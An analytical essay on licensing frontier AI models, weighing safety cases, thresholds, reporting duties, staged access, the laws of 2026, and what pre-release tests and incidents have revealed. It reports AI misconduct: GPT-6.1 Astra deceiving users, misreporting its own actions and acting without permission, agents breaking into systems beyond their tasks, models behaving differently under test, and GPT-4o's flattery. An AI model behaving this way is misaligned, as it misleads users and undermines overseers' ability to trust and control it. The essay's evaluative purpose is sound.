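The developer has to show which row its model belongs in. The official needs to know which harms are intolerable and how to recognise the ability to cause them, but not what else might be wrong with the model. Anderljung and colleagues counted an ability as dangerous only if access to the model made harm significantly more likely, which was their answer to the complaint that a chatbot may only repeat Wikipedia. But they admitted they did not know where to draw the line and that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. They also thought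 licensing the models of 2023 might be an excessive burden.

The second row covers surprises. The developer would repeat a short version of the assessment about every three months, since users may find new ways to get more out of the model, and would keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, officials could move the model to the first row. But a year without warning signs is weak evidence of safety when the danger depends on a skilled and patient attacker. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful launches had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

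Several large developers have written thresholds into their own policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

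Any such list can leave out important risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in that same version. Later that month it released a GPT-4o update that it soon had to undo because of the model's flattery, which no threshold in the framework covered. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drew up in 2025, tries to reduce this problem by telling developers to look for risks beyond the four it names (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation). That is sensible, but a duty to look for unnamed risks gives an official much weaker grounds for refusing a release than a named threshold does.

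The undated essay *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, accepts that dangerous abilities may become apparent only after deployment. It mentions that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, and that removing a model's safety training could cost as little as $200. The essay concludes from such cases that officials should intervene earlier and decide which systems are too risky to build, whereas critics of licensing conclude that officials should wait. Deciding before development could work for a system with an openly dangerous purpose, but it makes defects in a general-purpose model harder to define, because officials would have to judge a model that nobody can yet test.

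### Safety cases

A government can ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its model is safe enough for a stated setting. Officials then do not have to write the tests themselves. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model that is good at programming, and runs it only on its own computers. One part of its safety case might look like this:

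- **Claim:** a person with no hacking experience cannot use the service to take over a hospital's network.
- **Argument:** the model can't complete such an attack alone, and a beginner can't supply the missing steps.
- **Evidence:** beginners using the model made 200 attempts on practice networks, and all of them failed.
- **Rebuttal:** a real attacker can keep trying, and 200 failures are too few to rule out occasional success.

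The reviewer who wrote the rebuttal can calculate that if each attempt independently had a 1.5% chance of success, 200 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. Somebody who made 100 attempts would then have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To show by the same standard that 100 attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing a success, the developer would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

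The developer might reply by closing each account after ten attempted attacks. It would then need only about 580 failed attacks to support the claim. The reviewer would ask how easily the same person could open another account. This argument would fail if the developer published the weights, because it could no longer close anyone's account.

Neither side needs a full list of the model's faults for this exchange. The official must decide how much risk to a hospital is acceptable, and must be skilled enough to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. If a beginner later succeeds by connecting the model to a new tool, everyone can see which part of the argument was wrong, and the developer must repair it or restrict the service. But a safety case contains only the claims somebody thought to make, so one about hospital networks would not cover the man whose chatbot encouraged his suspicions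 of his neighbours.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. People at an AI company who are waiting to release a model have a similar reason to assume that it is safe. Paying independent reviewers to look for flaws in the safety case would help, if they had enough time and access to the model.

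### Unlawful until the developer justifies it

A safety case makes the developer responsible for proving that a system is safe. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes making this a legal requirement by presuming that high-risk AI is unlawful. To get a licence, a developer would have to show that its system is secure, accurate, appropriate, correctable and free of discrimination. The paper takes its definition of high risk from a draft of the EU's AI Act, which listed sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing.

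Malgieri and Pasquale have a good argument against waiting for harm. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion app, and then against ChatGPT. They think the authority was right, but many people who relied on these products were distressed to lose them. This was the entrenchment Collingridge described, at the level of individual users, and it meant that the authority could now harm people by banning a product as well as by allowing it. If it had refused permission at the start, nobody would have become attached.

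Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of research that found small tremors in the mouse movements of people who later searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. They would license a health service to use this pattern to offer early diagnosis, but forbid a company from using it to reject people. An official could tell the two uses apart because each applicant has to state a purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single purpose to state, so it would struggle to prove that the model is "appropriate". The proposal therefore suits companies that put a model to a particular use better than it suits the company that trains the model.

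Reversing the burden of proof means the company loses when nobody knows whether its model is defective, but it doesn't establish what counts as proof. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that somebody still has to work out the grounds for denying a licence, and critics complain about this gap. Under this presumption, banning a model that nobody can test may also do more harm than good if the company could reliably withdraw it, as in the two-period example.

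### Duties to investigate and report

Governments can also regulate how a developer works without judging its model. Casper and colleagues call this process regulation and contrast it with substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a rule about nutrition labels is a process rule. They think ignorance about AI's risks can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules now.

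That is a larger concession to the critics of licensing than the paper's combative tone suggests. Keeping a model off the market is clearly a substantive decision, so on this view an official who doesn't understand the risks may have a reason not to block it.

The stronger part of their argument is that a government that demands evidence before it regulates may never receive any, because companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep quiet. After Bing's chatbot threatened its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, since an injured person's lawyer may later find such a memo. Casper and colleagues would require developers to assess and record risks, and would let courts compare one developer's records with those of its competitors.

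They also point out that mistakes in process rules tend to do little harm. If legislators set the threshold for registration badly, some companies will fill in unnecessary forms. Opponents reply that the information collected will lead to heavier rules later. It might, but only if legislators conclude from it that heavier rules are necessary, and a democracy should not avoid learning about the technology it uses to prevent that.

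Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise hold views similar to theirs. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies. But the earlier article also supported a registry and incident reports, though it gave regulators no particular role in them.

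Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a registration scheme that she first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers of the most advanced models would tell the government, in confidence:

- how much computation and data they used, and where the data came from
- how many parameters the model has
- which tests they ran
- what they know about the model's abilities and risks

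They would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. The original threshold was set just above the size of GPT-4 because the government lacked knowledge of larger models, not because anyone had shown that danger began at that size.

Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The government could therefore stop sales quickly by suspending a registration. For example, if one developer reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had not tested for, officials could suspend similar models until somebody had checked them. This is a practical way to respond to an unforeseen failure, and it also puts pressure on foreign developers, but it works badly against criminals who run a copied model at home.

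The power to suspend also brings back the problem of definition. Hadfield would let officials suspend a model when they detect "significant enough risks", and somebody has to decide which risks qualify. Officials would still have an easier task than under licensing, because a model stays on the market unless they find a reason to remove it. They would also have the disclosures to guide their decision.

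Process duties may not reduce harm. A company can thoroughly assess and report a danger, then release the model anyway. Hadfield herself says that existing rules give developers no clear technical guidance, because there is no established science for measuring a given model's risks or reliably reducing them. Process duties help when somebody acts on the information. An incident report about one chatbot might lead other developers to test for the same fault, but a report that nobody reads only adds to the company's work.

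### Wider access in steps

Officials could license a model in stages. They could first allow the developer to use it internally, then to give access to selected security researchers, then to customers who have proved their identity, and then to the public. They would allow the developer to publish the weights last, if at all. At each stage the developer would have to show that the previous stage had gone acceptably. Officials would need to know what evidence would justify the next stage and what would reverse the last one, but they could fill in the list of defects along the way.

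Anderljung and colleagues mention experimental aircraft as a precedent. These may fly in the United States with a special certificate and under restrictions. OpenAI voluntarily released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February and, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse, the largest in November.

Staged access means fewer people are using a model when an unforeseen failure appears. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000, and the company releases the model to 1,000 people, then to 30,000, then to a million. The first two steps would probably not reveal the fault, since there is about a 73% chance that they would harm nobody. The third would harm about ten people. If the company had released the model to 100 million users at once, the fault would have harmed about 1,000. Those ten cases would reveal the fault only if somebody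 connected them, so staged access also needs incident reporting.

Staged access favours large companies, partly because they can afford to wait. A company with several products can rely on income from the others while officials consider its new model, but a start-up with one model may run out of money. Large companies also collect evidence faster. If the next step requires a record of a million users, a company that already has 100 million can enrol that many quickly, while a small competitor may never find them. The system also disadvantages developers who publish their weights, because they can't limit access in stages after publication.

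Lawmakers can reduce this effect. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies, for example by requiring proof only once a system affects more than a million people. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. But as Malgieri and Pasquale point out, a start-up that scores students' work may pose a high risk despite its size. An exemption for small companies would protect competition but leave those students less protected.

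### What the law requires in late 2026

Legislators have adopted thresholds and process duties much more readily than approval requirements. None of the four laws below requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a frontier model.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | No |
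| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and model reports, register, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus independent audits of compliance | No |

The European rules come closest to letting a regulator stop a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can show that it complies by following the code of practice, which involves sending the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In a February 2025 comparison, Casper and colleagues found that the EU fully met nine of their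 15 goals for gathering evidence, while the United States met one at the federal level.

The American laws rely more on publication. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, Illinois adds audits to requirements much like California's, so an auditor there checks compliance but does not license the release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before or at deployment, so officials may first read about the model on the day it is released.

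New York's rules also show that "registration" can mean collecting very different information. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the contents as the company's identity, contact details and ownership. Hadfield's register would contain the developer's tests and what the developer knows about the model's dangers. New York obtains some of that information through other duties, including a duty to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, which its regulator currently wants every quarter.

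National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that on 17 November 2026 its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. The separate penalty for certain filing failures is $1,000 a day, which over a year comes to less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) adds that the state is considering requiring emergency shut-off mechanisms.

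Like the California bill that Newsom vetoed, the New York law specifies harmful outcomes rather than faults in the model. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber-attack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Legislators could write this definition before any model had caused such a disaster.

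The same definition leaves out many of the harms that have reached the courts. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the act because they were not a single incident. New York has addressed that danger in a separate law on chatbots and minors, which the governor signed in October 2026, according to The Paypers. The law restricts emotionally manipulative or sycophantic responses and the encouragement of suicide. It takes effect on 1 June 2027 and will apply to chatbots that nobody has used yet.

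## What tests before release have found and missed

To obey New York's new law on chatbots and minors, a company will have to test how often its chatbot flatters or manipulates teenagers before letting any teenager use it. Since early 2025, developers and government testers have published enough results to check both the evidential reading, that such tests miss serious defects, and the practical reading, that they are too crude for a regulator to use.

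### From a score to a claim about harm

A test measures what a model does on tasks the testers chose, with the tools, time and safeguards they allowed. Some tests measure ability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network, and others measure conduct, such as whether it does so unasked. A standard set of tasks is called a benchmark.

Suppose a model solves 70% of the hacking puzzles in a benchmark. An official who concludes that releasing it would endanger hospitals is making several assumptions:

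- The model did not simply remember the answers from its training data.
- Hospital networks resemble the puzzles, including in how well people defend them.
- Attackers could get the same performance from the model, and could not do as well without it.
- The company's safeguards would not stop them.

A low score needs interpreting too, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model.

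### An attack in 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

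AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. Nobody was watching the practice network for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the exercise's ordinary IT systems, which makes the failure hard to interpret. AISI also expected the model to do better with more computation.

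With only ten attempts, 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming the attempts were independent. Even the lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. A licence based on the April results would have relied on tests of a weaker model than the one AISI tested later.

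AISI set no pass mark for the exercise, so Mythos Preview did not fail it, and Anthropic itself decided to withhold the model from general release. But AISI had built the exercise before any model could finish it, so an authority could have adopted it as a standard in advance, for example by refusing unrestricted release to any model that completed the attack.

### A written threshold for hacking

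OpenAI had published a written standard for cyber-attacks, its "Critical" level, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the two conditions for that level, either of which is enough. One is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

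On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a model called Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process.

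Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It built one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control.

The published threshold doesn't say how many critical systems count as "many", so OpenAI had to judge whether a browser and an operating system were enough. It chose the stricter answer, but a company in more of a hurry could have read the same words the other way. Even so, OpenAI named the danger, wrote down a threshold, tested for it and found the danger before release. For hacking, this is strong evidence against the practical reading.

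Although Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI released it on 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers. The model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other filters were meant to catch some of the rest. An official reviewing the release would therefore have had to judge the safeguards as well as the hacking ability, and safeguards are harder to judge because attackers keep inventing new tricks.

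### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and sometimes gave a false account of its own actions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it would also continue tasks without asking permission and use outside tools when that was unsafe.

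Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI did not publish that standard, and the press reports include no failure rate or written limit. If OpenAI had one internally, outsiders could not have applied it.

The defect was easy to describe in advance. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had published results for GPT-6 Astra on the same kind of conduct. One test, modelled on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left surrounding security systems open to tempt them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But there was no public rule on how much of this misconduct to accept.

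Such a rule would involve a trade-off, because a model that asked permission at every obstacle would stay within its limits but be nearly useless. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with restraint.

Tests of conduct can also disagree. Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack in a simulation. OpenAI's test had the opposite result. Both results may be right, since the settings differed, but an official who had seen only one would have been misled. OpenAI (2026) also noted on 22 September, almost three weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, that it had updated some of the alignment tests in the model's system card, its published safety report.

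### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

The objection to the safety case for hospital networks, that 200 clean tests were too few, applies to any rare fault. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model fails in about 3 of every 10,000 uses, there is still a 5% chance that 10,000 tests will find no failures. A tester who has seen no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. In general, *n* tests without a failure rule out rates above about 3/*n* at the same confidence level, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

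If the failure is a correct recipe for a nerve agent, even one could be too many. The arithmetic also overstates how much the tests can show, because it assumes that the test questions are a random sample of real ones and that the grader notices every failure.

Testers can learn more about a specific fault by deliberately trying to provoke it. An official would learn much more about the danger of a model revealing a dangerous recipe from ten thousand attempts by chemists to extract it than from ten thousand ordinary chats, but those attempts would not show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour in an obviously artificial test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

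### Forecasting from small tests

A model picks its words partly at random, so the same question may get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures that had not yet happened. They measured the probability that a question would produce the dangerous answer, not just whether it did, and this probability is informative even when the model refuses.

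Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a developer that tries more questions will find worse ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of a dangerous answer to the worst question among *n*. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it roughly follows

log(−log *Q*(*n*)) = *c* − *k* log *n*,

where *c* and *k* are constants. They estimated the constants from the ten worst questions in a small test and then extended the line.

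In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions gets the dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 gets it once in 1,000. The probability has risen from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its earlier size. By the formula, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in questions. The worst of 10,000 questions should then have a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of about 1 in 50. A developer that asked each of its 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no dangerous answers, but it could still forecast that they would appear as the number of questions grew.

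Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a safeguard will probably fail, but they would be a poor basis for a legal limit of, say, one failure in a million.

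The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, while popular models answer billions. They depended on users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers, but attackers have good reason to ask different ones. Somebody had to decide which answer was dangerous before measuring its probability, so the method is useful only for defects that people have already named.

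### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has looked for faults that nobody has listed, using people's conversations with its earlier models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues remove the old model's last reply from each conversation and have the new model write one instead. Another model then searches the new replies for new kinds of misconduct and counts the known kinds. If the company releases the new model, the researchers repeat the count on people's conversations with it to see how well the first count predicted the second.

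OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted how often 20 faults would occur, such as sexual content and lying about tool use, before they looked at the real figures. The median error across several models was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction might be 15.

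Replay predicted changes in how often faults occurred much better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble for earlier models and which the company relies on in launch decisions. For faults that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the existing tests did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The existing tests may still be good at finding severe failures, which is their other purpose.

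Williams and colleagues expected replay to predict fault rates better than assuming that the new model would behave just like the last one, but on their overall measure it did not. Replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 faults, though it did better where the rates had changed a lot. It also underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

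The best evidence for replay also comes from this odd habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody was looking for it. The researchers later found it by running their search on a simulated release of that model, so a pre-release test could have caught it without anyone knowing to look for it. This is still weak evidence, because it is a single success, achieved in hindsight, with a fairly common fault.

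This only partly supports the evidential reading. The researchers could find the fault before release only because millions of people had already used the previous model. Critics of licensing are right that use is an important source of knowledge, but in this case much of what researchers learned from the previous model's use also applied to the next model. Replay will be least useful for testing new abilities, because the old conversations will not contain them.

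OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also grades only one new reply per conversation. The study left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

A regulator doesn't have OpenAI's private data but could use public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a collection that volunteers agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. On average, the predicted fault rates were within about a factor of three of the real rates. For faults linked to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for other faults. An outside examiner could check a chatbot's everyday conversation this way, but would learn little about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

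### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can learn whether ordinary people can turn a model's knowledge into something dangerous only by watching them try. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave everyone internet access and a fully equipped laboratory. They also gave 77 participants, chosen at random, the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous questions. A usable definition of the defect requires comparing a model with a library, and this experiment comes close to that comparison.

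Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked alone on tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the volunteers with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of those with only the internet (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

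Because so few people finished, the researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results suggested that the models helped. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give a very large advantage, but weak evidence that they gave none.

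The study provides weaker evidence about a determined attacker or newer models. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but real attackers might also have more practice at using AI. The timing would also be a problem for a licensing authority, because two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to the volunteers before the eight weeks were over, and the results came out the following February.

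### What a benchmark score stands for

Hong and colleagues chose models that scored high on biology benchmarks, where the best models outperform experts. An official relying on those scores would have expected the models to help novices much more than they did. One explanation is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave volunteers the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Another explanation is that benchmarks test text, while much laboratory work depends on manual skill and observation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

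It is sometimes unclear what a test score measures. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often an AI judge found any fault in their replies to ordinary WildChat messages, some of which were just greetings. They compared this ranking with scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other grave misconduct. The 11 models in both lists were in almost the same order. Everyday faults may be a good sign of dangerous ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right. If it is the second, a regulator who relied on Petri's overall score would be refusing licences mostly because of everyday faults.

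Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because a perfect score, such as Astra's on ExploitBench, can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. AISI expects its undefended test networks to become too easy to distinguish the most capable models, and plans harder ones with people or software watching for intruders. A licensing statute that named a particular test would need frequent revision.

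### Which defects can officials test for?

| Defect | Can people define it before release? | What tests could show by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to attack computer networks | Yes | That a model can do it on practice or real software, with less certainty about well-defended networks |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes, as an advantage over the internet | Knowledge quickly, but practical help only through slow and expensive trials |
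| Exceeding instructions or hiding actions | Yes, but the acceptable rate is unsettled | Differences between models, though not always the same ones from test to test |
| Common faults in conversation | Mostly | Rough frequencies, if people used an earlier model in similar ways |
| Very rare faults | Only if somebody has thought of them | Some examples, but no reliable frequency |
| Harm that builds up over months | Partly | Very little |
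| Faults in uses that do not exist yet | No | Nothing directly |

Hacking is the ability best suited to a licence that depends on test results. A hacking task has a clear goal, a computer can check whether the model reached it, and one success is enough to prove the ability. Officials could write a threshold now, as OpenAI did, but they would have to define the vaguer words in OpenAI's wording and retest new versions of a model.

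For biological weapons, it is easier to define the defect than to measure it. Officials would have to act on benchmarks and expert judgement while the trials were still running, and would sometimes restrict a model that turned out to give very little help in making a weapon. That may be acceptable, but they should admit that the benchmark is a substitute for measuring how much the model helps.

For conduct, an authority would first have to publish a standard of the kind Jain mentioned. The authority could require a new model to do no worse than the last one on agreed tests. It would then not have to choose an absolute limit, but a new model could pass while doing as badly as the last one.

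None of these methods is much use for detecting harm to a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night. Each reply may look kind on its own, so a grader who reads one at a time would pass them all. Researchers could run a trial like Hong and colleagues' and follow young volunteers for two months, if an ethics board allowed it. But if the chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 153 volunteers would have a 98% chance of including no cases. Researchers would need about 30,000 volunteers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and they would then have to work out whether the chatbot had caused it.

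## What failures in use have shown

When a company releases a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, it runs a far larger trial than any researcher could afford, and some of the results become public as incidents. An incident supports the argument against licensing only if nobody could reasonably have found the fault earlier. If testers could have found it but didn't look, the lesson is to test more carefully. Four questions help to tell these situations apart:

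- Had anyone described this type of failure in print before the release?
- Could a test that existed at the time have found it?
- Did anyone find it before the release?
- What revealed it in the end?

### What people did with GPT-3

The strongest support for the argument comes from OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, a language model that it opened to outside developers and researchers in June 2020. OpenAI had studied misuse since 2018, with particular attention to influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading text. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

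OpenAI's early limit on the length of GPT-3's output shows how a prediction can mislead regulators. OpenAI set the limit because people in past influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study then found that it had little effect on how often customers broke the rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger. An official in 2020 would probably have read the same research and might have made the limit a condition of a licence. OpenAI could change its own rule after one study, but a legal condition would probably have lasted longer.

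OpenAI's policy was to learn by releasing gradually. It began with a small group of users, reviewed how customers used the model, capped their usage, and tested new uses with a few of them. It ended its waiting list once it had more confidence in its ability to catch misuse. The company argued that release had taught it far more than research alone could have. It also found that academic benchmarks seldom reflected the misuse it saw, so it built its own tests and ran them on its InstructGPT models as part of its checks before deployment.

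The account is weaker evidence than it first appears. OpenAI grouped misuse it had not anticipated with misuse it had expected to be rarer, and gave no figures for either. People had been sending spam about dubious medicines long before GPT-3, so at least in that example, OpenAI learned from use what people wanted from the model rather than discovering a new type of harm. The examples are also fairly mild, so they show that learning from use can work when mistakes do little harm, as Collingridge would have expected.

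### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained in unusual detail how the update had passed review.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its offline tests, which use prepared questions instead of live users, generally looked good, but none of those it used in launch decisions measured flattery. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of people using the old version. Employees who specialise in model behaviour had talked to the model too. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported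 flattery. OpenAI gave the good test and trial results more weight than the employees' vague unease, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered its biggest mistake.

OpenAI then monitored early use of the update and read users' feedback. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

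OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, and employees had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. A simple test would probably have found the problem. If the update flattered people excessively in one of every 20 conversations, a hundred test conversations would have had a 99% chance of including at least one example. Deciding how much flattery is excessive would have been harder, but testers could have compared the update with the version it replaced. OpenAI afterwards added tests for flattery to its launch process. It also decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even without exact measurements, and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early.

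The episode is a problem for people who want to learn about defects from use, because the small trial was a form of use and its result was misleading. A trial reveals a fault only if somebody measures the right thing, and users' ratings did not reveal the flattery because people often like agreeable replies. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' ratings, which probably made the flattery worse.

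Critics can still point out that OpenAI had to learn from its users how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, because testing the model alone could not have shown this. The company wrote that people had begun to ask for such advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. The change matters because flattery is only a nuisance when somebody wants comments on a poem, but it could do real damage when that person is deciding whether to leave a marriage.

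### A predicted attack

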